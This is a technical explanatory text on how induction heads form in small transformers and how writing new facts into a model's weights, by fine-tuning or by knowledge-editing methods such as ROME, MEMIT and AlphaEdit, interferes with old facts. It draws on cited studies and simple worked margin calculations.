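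Token frequency also affected the trained matrices. In W_match, the associations for capital letters were weaker than those for lower-case letters, which are more common in the text and so served as triggers more often. The associations in W_out were about equally strong because the output tokens were drawn uniformly.

### Global bigrams come first

When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, including W_F, the model learned the global bigrams well before the induction head. They measured how far W_F diverged from the true bigram frequencies, and both this divergence and the loss on ordinary tokens dropped quickly in the first steps. The recall of W_out also rose early, but this improved the in-context predictions only slightly, and the complete induction head took longer to form.

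The single-matrix theory explains the difference. W_F receives the current token directly, so it has a useful gradient from the first step, and nearly every position in the text is a training example for it. The attention memories get their gradient through W_out, and only the triggers are training examples for them.

Later in training, the recall of W_out and the match between W_F and the bigram frequencies both worsened slightly. Bietti and colleagues offer an explanation other than forgetting. W_F receives the output of the induction head as well as the current token, and it may learn to use both to select the prediction. The hand-built targets would then no longer describe the best solution, so a lower probe score would not mean a worse model.

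The order did not depend on the simplifications. The probes and losses behaved similarly when Bietti and colleagues also trained the embeddings, used a non-linear feed-forward layer and added layer normalization. Using four attention heads per layer made the memories harder to find. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token, but several heads in the second layer acted together as the induction head.

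### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden drop in the loss that usually accompanies the formation of an induction head. They gave a two-layer attention-only transformer two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the two. The model had to return the label of the matching image. They used 50 images and five labels and reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model could not store the pairings in its weights.

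The loss first levelled off at log 2, where the model gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy was 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among all five labels. The loss then fell suddenly to nearly zero as the heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. Accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. During the whole of training, they replaced the activity of one part of the mechanism with what a perfect version would produce, and let the rest learn. They did this in a model with a single active head in the second layer:

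| Part supplied in perfect form | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Nearly the same |
| The whole first layer | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
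| The first layer and matching | Smooth exponential fall |

They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer, matching the current image with an earlier one, and copying the label. These correspond roughly to W_prev, W_match and W_out. Each part develops smoothly when the other two are already in place, and the plateau appears when at least two must develop together.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, a product of three vectors trained with a squared loss. If each vector already points in the right direction, only three numbers remain, and their product should be 1:

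```
loss  = ½ (1 − abc)²
da/dt = bc (1 − abc)        and likewise for b and c
```

If a, b and c all start at 0.01, their product takes 99 units of time to reach one half. If c is fixed at 1, it takes 4.6 units, and if b and c are both fixed at 1, it takes 0.7. With two factors left to learn, this is the same as the factored memory, where small values grow exponentially. With three, each factor's gradient contains the product of the other two, which are both small at first, so early growth is even slower.

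The toy problem treats its three numbers alike, so it implies no order. A real induction head is less symmetrical. Even an untrained attention layer passes on an average that contains the right answer, so W_out can start to learn on its own. The plateau at 50 per cent seems to fit this, because the model could already name the labels in the sequence. Learning to copy nevertheless accounted for part of the delay, possibly because the first-layer heads made some of the early predictions directly. When Singh and colleagues cut the path from these heads to the output, the loss rose early in training but hardly at all at the end. The second-layer head may therefore still have had to learn copying after the model reached the plateau.

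Clamping also showed that the mechanism is redundant. The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and most of them became induction heads. After training, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent whether the strongest head was removed or was the only one kept. Each of the eight could learn the task when trained without the others, though more slowly. The usual test of removing one head at a time would have suggested that seven of the eight did almost nothing.

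### How far the accounts agree

Muşat and colleagues, whose proof gives the same order, also trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices, on lists of items and labels. The trained weights had the predicted structure. In the first layer, each position attended to the previous one, and in the second, each item matched its own label.

In their theory, the previous-token memory forms soon after the matching memory, and both form much later than the output memory when the list is long. Infrequent measurements during training could therefore make the two attention memories seem to form at the same time. This may be why Bietti and colleagues found clear evidence that W_out forms first but only suggestive evidence about the order of the other two.

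Clamping shows which parts delay each other rather than which finishes first, so the experiments by Singh and colleagues do not test the order directly. In one experiment, supplying perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the loss curve, which fits the theory that this part forms quickly once the others are ready. However, the model still had to learn to copy the previous token's information forward, whereas Bietti and colleagues remove the need to learn this by freezing the matrix G.

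Some theoretical work can't settle the order in which the parts of an induction head form, because its training procedure sets that order. Muşat and colleagues include in this group the three-step proof by Bietti and colleagues and *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024). The latter shows that a two-layer transformer can learn in stages to continue Markov chains, which are sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024) also concerns Markov chains, and follows how transformers learn simple statistics such as bigrams. A token in a Markov chain can have several successors in the same sequence, so the model has to estimate frequencies as well as copy.

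### Data that slow the induction head down

Bietti and colleagues compared learning curves for different choices of triggers. The induction head formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers were chosen at random for each sequence. They inferred from the recall probes that few or rare triggers slow the learning of W_out, because the data then contain fewer output tokens. They also inferred that random triggers slow the learning of the attention memories, because W_match has to store an association for every character that might be a trigger instead of a handful. The comparison is imperfect because, when the triggers are fixed, the probe for W_match tests only those triggers, which is an easier test.

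Singh and colleagues found a similar division by clamping two parts and training the third. Adding image classes made the model learn matching more slowly but didn't slow copying, while adding labels made it learn copying much more slowly but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so one could not tell from the loss curve alone which part was responsible.

| Change in the data | Memory that slows down | Kind of evidence |
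|---|---|---|
| Fewer or rarer triggers | W_out | Recall probes |
| Triggers vary between sequences | W_match and W_prev | Recall probes |
| More classes of image | W_match | Clamping |
| More labels | W_out | Clamping |
| Longer list of pairs | All three, W_match and W_prev most | Proof and experiments |

The last row comes from Muşat and colleagues, who suggest that this result could also explain why bursts of repeated words encourage in-context learning, as earlier experiments had found. Words in natural text tend to occur in such bursts, with several uses close together. This shortens the distance between related tokens, which might have the same effect as a shorter list. Muşat and colleagues did not test this explanation.

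The choice of output tokens affects both what the head learns and how fast. Bietti and colleagues trained one model on outputs drawn uniformly and another on outputs drawn from each trigger's usual successors. The first model did well on both usual and unusual outputs, while the second did worse on unusual ones. W_F already predicts the usual successors, so their residuals are small and the head receives little gradient from them. Recall for W_prev was about the same in both models, because reading the previous token is useful whatever the output is.

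Varying the triggers also makes the head more general. A head trained with random triggers responded to any repeated character, while one trained with fixed triggers responded only to those triggers. With random triggers, the model then had to determine whether to use the head's output.

### Larger steps, with spikes

The learning rate also changes the speed. Cabannes and colleagues trained the same three matrices with full-batch gradient descent on 16,384 sequences of 256 tokens, with a vocabulary of 64. They tracked the margins of five tokens and the loss on output tokens, excluding each trigger's first occurrence.

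In experiments that trained only W_out, with d = 64 and learning rates from 20 to 200, the margins mostly rose. Larger steps reduced the loss faster but also caused some spikes in the loss and oscillations in the margins, which were attributed to overlap between the embeddings. This setup is close to the single-matrix problem, but untrained attention adds noise by mixing the whole sequence into each input.

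Training all three matrices, with learning rates from 2 to 20 and widths of 64 and 128, produced more frequent spikes at large learning rates. But large steps also helped much more later in training, and the final losses were small enough to suggest that the model had learned the induction head. The margins of W_out oscillated more at first than when it was trained alone. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that changes in the attention matrices added to the oscillation by altering the inputs to W_out. Once attention had settled, the margins of different tokens grew at similar speeds, helped by the output tokens being about equally common. The wider model learned faster, as expected if random vectors overlap less at greater width.

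Most of the difference between these learning rates and the 0.2 to 1 that Bietti and colleagues used comes from momentum. With their momentum of 0.9, steps in a constant direction add up to about ten times the nominal learning rate, so the two ranges overlap. The runs by Cabannes and colleagues show that an induction head can form despite spikes. They tested only plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset and reported only the training loss, so their results do not show whether large steps help as much with Adam or on new sequences.

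### When the context and the stored bigrams disagree

Once the induction head and W_F have both formed, the model adds their scores, which are often highest for different tokens. In Wang and Sato's formula for strong attention memories, the score of answer v after token a is about log π(v | a) + τ f, where π is the stored bigram frequency, f is the fraction of earlier occurrences of a that were followed by v, and τ is the strength of W_out.

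The stored part is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive and can only lower an answer's score. For a successor that never followed a given token in training, it would be minus infinity, and the model could never copy that pair from the text. Wang and Sato therefore replace zero frequencies with a small positive floor, which gives all unseen successors the same penalty.

The head must be stronger when the context is mixed than when it is consistent. Suppose "a" appeared three times, followed twice by "b" and once by "c", and the stored frequencies are 0.001 for "b" and 0.3 for "c". The head adds 2τ/3 to the score of "b" and τ/3 to that of "c". The score of "b" is higher than that of "c" only if τ/3 exceeds log 300 = 5.7, so τ has to be above 17. If "b" had followed "a" every time, τ would only have to exceed 5.7.

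While the attention memories are still weak, position matters as well. Wang and Sato calculate that when all associations have strength 1 and the model uses relative position vectors, the first layer gives the previous token a weight of e/(t + e − 1) at position t, where e is Euler's number. The weight is 0.40 at position 5 and 0.03 at position 100. Suppose "a" is followed once by "b", at position 20, and once by "c", later in the text, and neither pair is stored. The model favours "c" if it comes at most seven positions after "b", and "b" if the gap is longer. Strong memories remove this dependence on position, so a partly trained model can choose a different token from a fully trained one.

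In Wang and Sato's test with capitals that each appeared with two words, the model sometimes ignored both words and answered from its stored knowledge. This was more likely when the two pairings were equally common, which the formula explains, because each word then gets only τ/2 from the head. It was also more likely when one pairing made up nearly all of the prompt. The formula predicts the opposite in that case, because the more common word gets almost the full τ.

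The induction head does not weaken over time in this model, but it might in others. Singh and colleagues note earlier work in which in-context learning appeared and then faded with further training, when the model could solve the task in more than one way. Their own task reassigns the labels in every sequence, so the model cannot solve it from stored knowledge, and the task cannot be used to study when such knowledge displaces copying.

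### Evidence from large language models

Induction heads became prominent through a study of language models trained on ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve over a long text:

```
score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token      (averaged over texts)
```

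A more negative in-context learning score means the model benefits more from earlier text. According to Singh and colleagues, induction heads in large models emerge around the time the loss drops markedly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise says that they appear abruptly, at the same time as a sharp gain in in-context learning. The score isn't evidence of which mechanism produced the gain, because any mechanism that uses earlier text lowers it. Removing heads is a more direct test, and the review reports that these experiments confirmed the role of induction heads in attention-only models.

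Wang and Sato cite a 2023 case study by Bansal and colleagues of a much larger transformer, with 66 billion parameters. Many of its induction heads were among the attention heads most important for in-context learning. The study examined the model after training, so it is evidence that induction heads matter at that scale but does not show how they formed.

The experiments that separate the three memories all used two-layer transformers on artificial tasks, with vocabularies of at most a few hundred tokens or a few dozen images. They would be difficult to repeat in a large language model. Recall probes need a list of target associations for a known matrix, but Bietti and colleagues point out that extra heads and layers make it hard to tell which matrix holds which association, and that the mechanism can end up in different heads in different training runs. Clamping needs a perfect version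 of each part, and Singh and colleagues found several previous-token heads feeding several induction heads even in their small model.

Singh and colleagues suggest that if more labels make copying harder to learn, a larger vocabulary may also delay the induction head in a language model. Developers often prefer large vocabularies because they pack more text into the same number of tokens. However, the experiments used image labels, and language models add a further complication because their tokens differ enormously in frequency.

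## Writing new facts into a matrix that already holds others

In the cases so far, the training data stayed the same throughout. However, developers often continue training a finished model on new material, and most of the old facts stop appearing in the batches. Gradient descent no longer strengthens those facts, but the updates that store new ones can still damage them.

Writing a new fact can damage old ones in two ways. If the key is already stored, as when a company gets a new chief executive, the new answer has to replace the old one. A new key, such as a person the model has never read about, replaces nothing and harms an old association only if the two keys overlap.

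### Replacing an answer

Suppose a matrix has two possible answers and gradient flow trains one key on the old answer until its margin is m. The data then switch to the other answer. With η = 1 and no other keys, the margin equation gives

```
time to build a margin of m            (exp m + m − 1) / 2
time to bring that margin back to 0    (m + 1 − exp(−m)) / 2
```

A margin of 4 takes 28.8 units of time to build and 2.5 to remove. A margin of 10 takes about 11,000 units to build and 5.5 to remove. Building is slower because of saturation, in which the residual shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the first example of the new answer has a residual close to 1.

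A few new documents can undo a long period of training, which is useful when the fact has changed but harmful when the documents are false. If the training data still includes texts with the old answer, their gradients oppose the change, and the logit margin between the two answers settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.

### The recall window for a new key

For a new key, start from the two-key equations of Cabannes and colleagues and leave one key out of the data. If only key 2 appears, p1 is zero and

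```
m2_new = m2 + 2η r2
m1_new = m1 − ρ × 2η r2
```

Each rise in the new margin therefore lowers the old one by ρ times as much. The same holds with the roles reversed. If gradient descent first trained key 1 alone to a margin of m, key 2 already has a margin of −ρm before it has appeared once, because the matrix gives it key 1's answer. After the new margin has risen by a total of r, the two margins are

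```
old:  m − ρr
new:  r − ρm
```

Both facts are recalled only while ρm < r < m/ρ. With m = 4, r must lie between 2 and 8 for ρ = 0.5, and between 3.8 and 4.2 for ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 0.95, the new fact's margin can reach only about 0.4, a probability of 60 per cent, before the old fact is lost. When ρ reaches 1, the keys are identical and no value of r allows both facts to be recalled.

The window in which both facts are recalled always closes if training continues on the new key alone, because the new margin grows without limit. At η = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the matrix under gradient flow recalls the new fact from time 1.4 and loses the old one at about time 206. At ρ = 0.95, the window lasts only from time 2.4 to 2.8. Gradient descent with η = 1 then skips the window, since r is 3.7 after two steps and 4.7 after three, and the matrix never recalls both facts at once.

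A positive overlap is harmful only if the answers differ. If both keys have the same answer, writing one strengthens the other.

The optimizer can also cause interference. In the earlier France and Japan memory, the keys are orthogonal, so a plain gradient write for Japan does not affect France. But a sign-descent step on Japan alone, with η = 1, raises Japan's margin by 2.24 and lowers France's by 0.32, as if the keys overlapped by 0.14. Adam rescales each weight's update in a similar way, so fine-tuning with Adam can probably damage facts that plain gradient descent would leave intact.

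### Which old facts go first

An old fact with margin m_i and overlap ρ_i is lost when r exceeds m_i/ρ_i, so at a given overlap the facts with the smallest margins, often the rare ones, are lost first. Late in training on clean data, a fact 100 times rarer than another has a margin lower by log 100 ≈ 4.6. Suppose the two margins are 8 and 3.4, and writing a new fact whose key overlaps both old keys by 0.5 requires r = 8. Both margins fall by 4, so the common fact keeps a margin of 4 and the rare one is lost.

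Surprising facts do more damage because they require larger writes. With two answers, raising the new answer from probability q to 90 per cent takes a rise of

```
r = log 9 + log((1 − q)/q)
```

This is 4.4 for q = 0.1, 9.1 for q = 0.001 and 13.7 for q = 0.00001. An old fact with a margin of 4 and an overlap of 0.5 survives the first of these writes but not the other two.

The losses also add up when several new facts have the same answer. In 1,024 dimensions, random keys overlap by about 0.03, so one rise of 9.1 changes an old margin by about 0.3. A hundred such writes change it by about 2.8 in either direction if the overlaps have random signs, and lower it by about 28 if the overlaps are all positive.

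### Fine-tuning a model on new people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested this in a transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it with sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on new people only.

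Accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Some old knowledge survived even when the loss on the original people was close to that of a model that knew no individuals. Interference should produce this pattern, because it lowers margins by different amounts and reverses only some of them. Weight decay was too weak to cause the collapse, because at the learning rate of 0.00003 it shrinks the weights by about 0.03 per cent in 100 steps.

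The starting point of −ρm also has a counterpart in these experiments. Before fine-tuning, the model made confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen, and its loss on them was higher than if it had guessed from the overall frequencies of the attributes. This overconfidence appeared as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals. For each new person, gradient descent therefore has to remove a wrong answer first, which itself takes a large write.

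Further training on people already in the pre-training data caused no such collapse, so the damage came from the new keys and not from fine-tuning itself. In a second experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pre-training, the model predicted these people's attributes well but got only about half of the others' right. Fine-tuning on the others raised accuracy on them to nearly 70 per cent without a rapid loss elsewhere.

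Two further tests suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the right tokens. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a small network with one hidden layer and no attention, which learned 8,192 random key-answer pairs with 30 possible answers and then received new pairs. Its keys had 64 dimensions, so two of them typically overlapped by about 0.125. The reproduction is good evidence that feed-forward memories alone can produce the effect, although the match with the large model is qualitative.

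When the data switched repeatedly from one group of people to another, forgetting was much faster than learning, as it is for a single key. At small learning rates, the model sometimes recovered part of its accuracy on an old group without seeing that group again. This recovery doesn't fit the two-key model. If the overlap is positive and the answers differ, the old margin can never rise while only the new key is in the data. Zucchet and colleagues don't explain the recovery.

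### Surprising texts spill into other contexts

Overlap should also make a new answer appear where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords. One text claims that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. During ordinary training, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with a single text for 20 to 40 batches. They then gave the model prompts on the same theme but unrelated to the text's claim. After training on the joy text, one model said that polluted water might be vermilion.

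Training on a text can make its keyword more likely in unrelated prompts, an effect called priming. It is measured by how many times more likely the keyword becomes. Of eight measurements made before training, the keyword's probability in its own text predicted priming best. Priming was clear when that probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of the text, one every 20 batches, were enough to produce priming.

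The correlation also appears within each group of 110 texts that share a keyword. These texts share the same test prompts, so the keyword's starting probability in those prompts is the same for all of them. A rare keyword may have more room to rise because the score is a ratio, but that can't explain the correlation within a group.

The single-matrix account explains several of these results. A keyword that starts out less likely needs a larger rise in probability. Prompts on other themes, whose keys presumably overlap less with the new text, showed much weaker priming. Two texts on different themes, inserted together, caused as much priming as each did alone. But the account also predicts that priming grows as the model memorises the text. During the first five training steps, this happened in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

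They found two ways to reduce priming:

- **Stepping stones.** They rewrote a text so that intermediate sentences led up to the keyword, which made it less surprising. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The cost is that someone, or another model, has to write the extra sentences.
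- **Dropping the largest updates.** They discarded the 8 per cent of parameter updates that were largest and applied the rest. In PaLM-2, priming fell by a median of 96 per cent, memorisation was largely intact, and prediction of Wikipedia text did not get worse. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent preserved both memorisation and priming.

The first result supports the view that surprise causes the spill, because the intervention changed the surprise but not the content. The two-key model does not explain the second result.

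A new fact can also go in the prompt instead of the weights. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. However, the model then needs the text in every prompt where the fact matters.

### Three remedies on the two-key example

Replay mixes old examples into the new data. Projection removes the part of each write that would affect old keys. The delta rule subtracts the matrix's current output for a key from the target, so writing stops once the output reaches the target.

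Each run in the table starts with an old fact trained alone to a margin of 4, which gives the new key a margin of −2 for ρ = 0.5 and −3.8 for ρ = 0.95. The table shows the margins after 50 steps, with η = 1 for the first three rows and η = 0.5 for the delta rule.

| Update | Old, ρ = 0.5 | New, ρ = 0.5 | Old, ρ = 0.95 | New, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 0.7 | 4.6 | about −4 | 4.6 |
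| Replay, half of the data | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Projected write | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Delta rule | 2.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

### Replay repairs damage after it has happened

Replay returns the old key to the data alongside the new one, so the two-key equations guarantee that the matrix eventually recalls both facts. The old margin still falls at first. The residual starts at 0.02 for the old key and 0.98 for the new one, so the replayed examples barely change the weights until the old margin has fallen. At ρ = 0.95, the old margin drops from 4 to below 0.5 within six steps, at which point both facts are just correct. Both margins then rise together, but need more than 1,100 further steps to reach 4.

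Zucchet and colleagues saw the same sequence. The model lost much of its knowledge at first, even when training replayed biographies of the original people, but the replay helped it recover and reduced the final loss of accuracy.

Replay also requires the developer to keep the old data, and each replayed example uses computation that could have gone to a new one. Replay doesn't directly protect old facts outside the replayed sample, and a language model holds far more facts than a short update could replay.

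### Projection protects only the keys it knows

A write for the new key changes the matrix by an outer product with e_2. If we replace e_2 with its component orthogonal to e_1, the write no longer affects the old key. The same gradient step then raises the new margin by only 1 − ρ² times as much, which is 75 per cent for ρ = 0.5 and about 10 per cent for ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 0.95, the new fact needs about 25 steps to become correct instead of three.

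However, to raise the new margin by the same amount, the projected write needs a norm 1/√(1 − ρ²) times that of an ordinary write, or 3.2 times at ρ = 0.95. This larger change is along directions that may overlap with other, unprotected keys.

Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts by direct calculation instead of training, uses this idea on a large scale. The editor treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory and computes a key k for the fact and a vector v that the matrix should return. With R = V₁ − W K₁ as the difference between the desired and current outputs for a batch of new keys K₁, three common methods add

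```
ROME (one fact):  (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀk)
MEMIT:            R K₁ᵀ (K_p K_pᵀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ + K₀ K₀ᵀ)⁻¹
AlphaEdit:        R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹
```

K₀ contains the keys of old knowledge, K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, and P is the projection onto directions that the old keys do not use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced the third formula in *AlphaEdit* (2024) and estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

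MEMIT's formula also protects old keys, but it balances their errors against those of the new facts. If the old and new keys are linearly independent, as the two keys are, these goals don't conflict, and the solution equals the projected write. Once the old keys fill the space, MEMIT spreads some error across old and new facts, while AlphaEdit allows no change in the directions that the old keys use most.

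AlphaEdit's formula can also leave an edit incomplete, because the term I penalises large changes. For a single edit with keys of length 1, the output moves only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to its target, where s = 1 − ρ² in the two-key case. This fraction is 43 per cent for ρ = 0.5 and 9 per cent for ρ = 0.95. The keys in a real model are not scaled to length 1, and a smaller penalty lets the edit go further, so these fractions mainly show the direction of the effect.

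Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using a test set that replaces true facts with false ones. They then measured how often the model preferred the new answer, and how often it was still right about neighbouring subjects, for which its answers should not have changed.

| Method | New answer, LLaMA3-8B | Neighbours, LLaMA3-8B | New answer, GPT-J | Neighbours, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
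| No edits | 7.9% | 89.5% | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 46.6% | 92.2% | 43.4% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.6% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 75.5% |

Both measures compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that has lost the relevant knowledge scores around 50 per cent. By this standard, fine-tuning and ROME leave little knowledge of the neighbours. AlphaEdit preserves clearly more, but it still loses more than 20 percentage points on LLaMA3-8B. Neighbouring subjects probably have keys close to the edited ones, and the projection protects those keys only as far as they lie in directions the Wikipedia sample covers.

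The proof that AlphaEdit leaves old knowledge unchanged requires directions in which the old keys have exactly zero component. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free to edit. Each edit therefore changes the old outputs slightly, and these changes can accumulate.

### Ten thousand edits

In a 2026 follow-up, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The share of edits for which the model preferred the new answer was:

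| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models perform at chance on both the edits and neighbouring facts. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions have run out. The two-key model makes this plausible, because each new independent key uses up one direction, and there are only as many directions as the keys have dimensions.

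GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with that explanation. AlphaEdit penalises changes to the outputs of earlier edits, so it should keep a damaged edit damaged rather than repair it. Suresh and Hariharan say that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. In that case, the scores at 5,000 edits may be unreliable too.

The broader tests give better evidence of gradual damage. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. GPT-J and GPT2-XL declined less, but they started from lower scores.

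AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. On Gemma-2, it made the new answer more likely than the old one in only 45 per cent of cases. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer, which rescales the output and so breaks the assumption that the edit adds to it linearly. On Phi-3, the score was 49 per cent, but the unedited model already scored 46 per cent and gave Paris and Berlin almost equal probabilities when only one was correct, which suggests a fault in the test at least as much as in the method.

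In the reproduction, the edited models produced incoherent text. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the problem in the unedited models but not in the edited ones, so the edits themselves may cause some of the damage.

### The delta rule stops the write

Under plain gradient descent, a write for a new key doesn't depend directly on the size of the matrix's current output, only on the residual, which never quite reaches zero. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, proposed delta gradient descent, in which each update also depends on the current state of the weights. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, write it as

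```
W_new = W + η (u − W e) eᵀ        with  η = λ / (1 + λ eᵀe)
```

where e is the current key, u is the signal that plain gradient descent would write (minus the gradient with respect to the output), and λ is a positive setting. The correction is −η W e eᵀ, which removes a share η of whatever the matrix returns for this key. For keys of length 1, η is always below 1.

Applied to the two-key example with the cross-entropy signal, the new margin M follows

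```
M_new = (1 − η) M + 2η / (1 + exp M)
```

The new fact's margin settles at 0.67 instead of growing forever, so the damage to the old fact also stops. If the old margin starts at 4 and the overlap ρ is 0.5, the old margin ends at 2.7 however long training lasts, whereas plain gradient descent loses the old fact after about 200 steps. At ρ = 0.95, the new margin has to rise by 4.5 to reach 0.67, and the old fact is lost before the new margin gets there. With the same starting margin, the rule preserves the old fact for overlaps up to about 0.92.

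That figure flatters the rule, because plain gradient descent built the old margin. If the delta rule had trained both facts, each would stop at the same target margin T. The new key would start at −ρT and rise by (1 + ρ)T, leaving the old fact with

```
T (1 − ρ − ρ²)
```

This is positive only for overlaps below 0.62. The rule limits the effect of a write but does not direct the write away from other keys.

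The delta rule's clearest advantage is in replacing an answer. If an old answer has a margin of 10, plain gradient descent with η = 0.5 takes 11 steps to reverse it, because each step moves the margin by at most 1. The delta rule takes three, because it also removes half of the old output at each step.

The drawbacks are small margins and weaker confidence. A margin of 0.67 between two answers gives a probability of 66 per cent, and any later write with enough overlap can reverse the margin. A different target would allow a larger margin but would require larger writes.

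ROME's formula, as written above, is the delta rule in the limit of very large λ, where a full step makes the matrix return exactly v. ROME's results after 2,000 edits therefore suggest that the correction alone does not protect neighbouring facts, although ROME chooses v differently and changes only one layer.

Evidence that the delta rule reduces forgetting in language models is still limited. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for a model called HOPE on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new texts. HOPE combines the delta rule with memories that update at different speeds and a component that learns its own update rule, so its results do not show how much the delta rule contributes.

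Peng and colleagues use the rule for images, where the matrix changes while the model scans a single picture. Their version also multiplies the old matrix by a retention factor below 1 at every step, which weakens every association, including those whose keys are orthogonal to the new one. This suits a temporary memory better than a permanent one. The researchers had to cap the step sizes because training became unstable when the memories computed their own without a limit.
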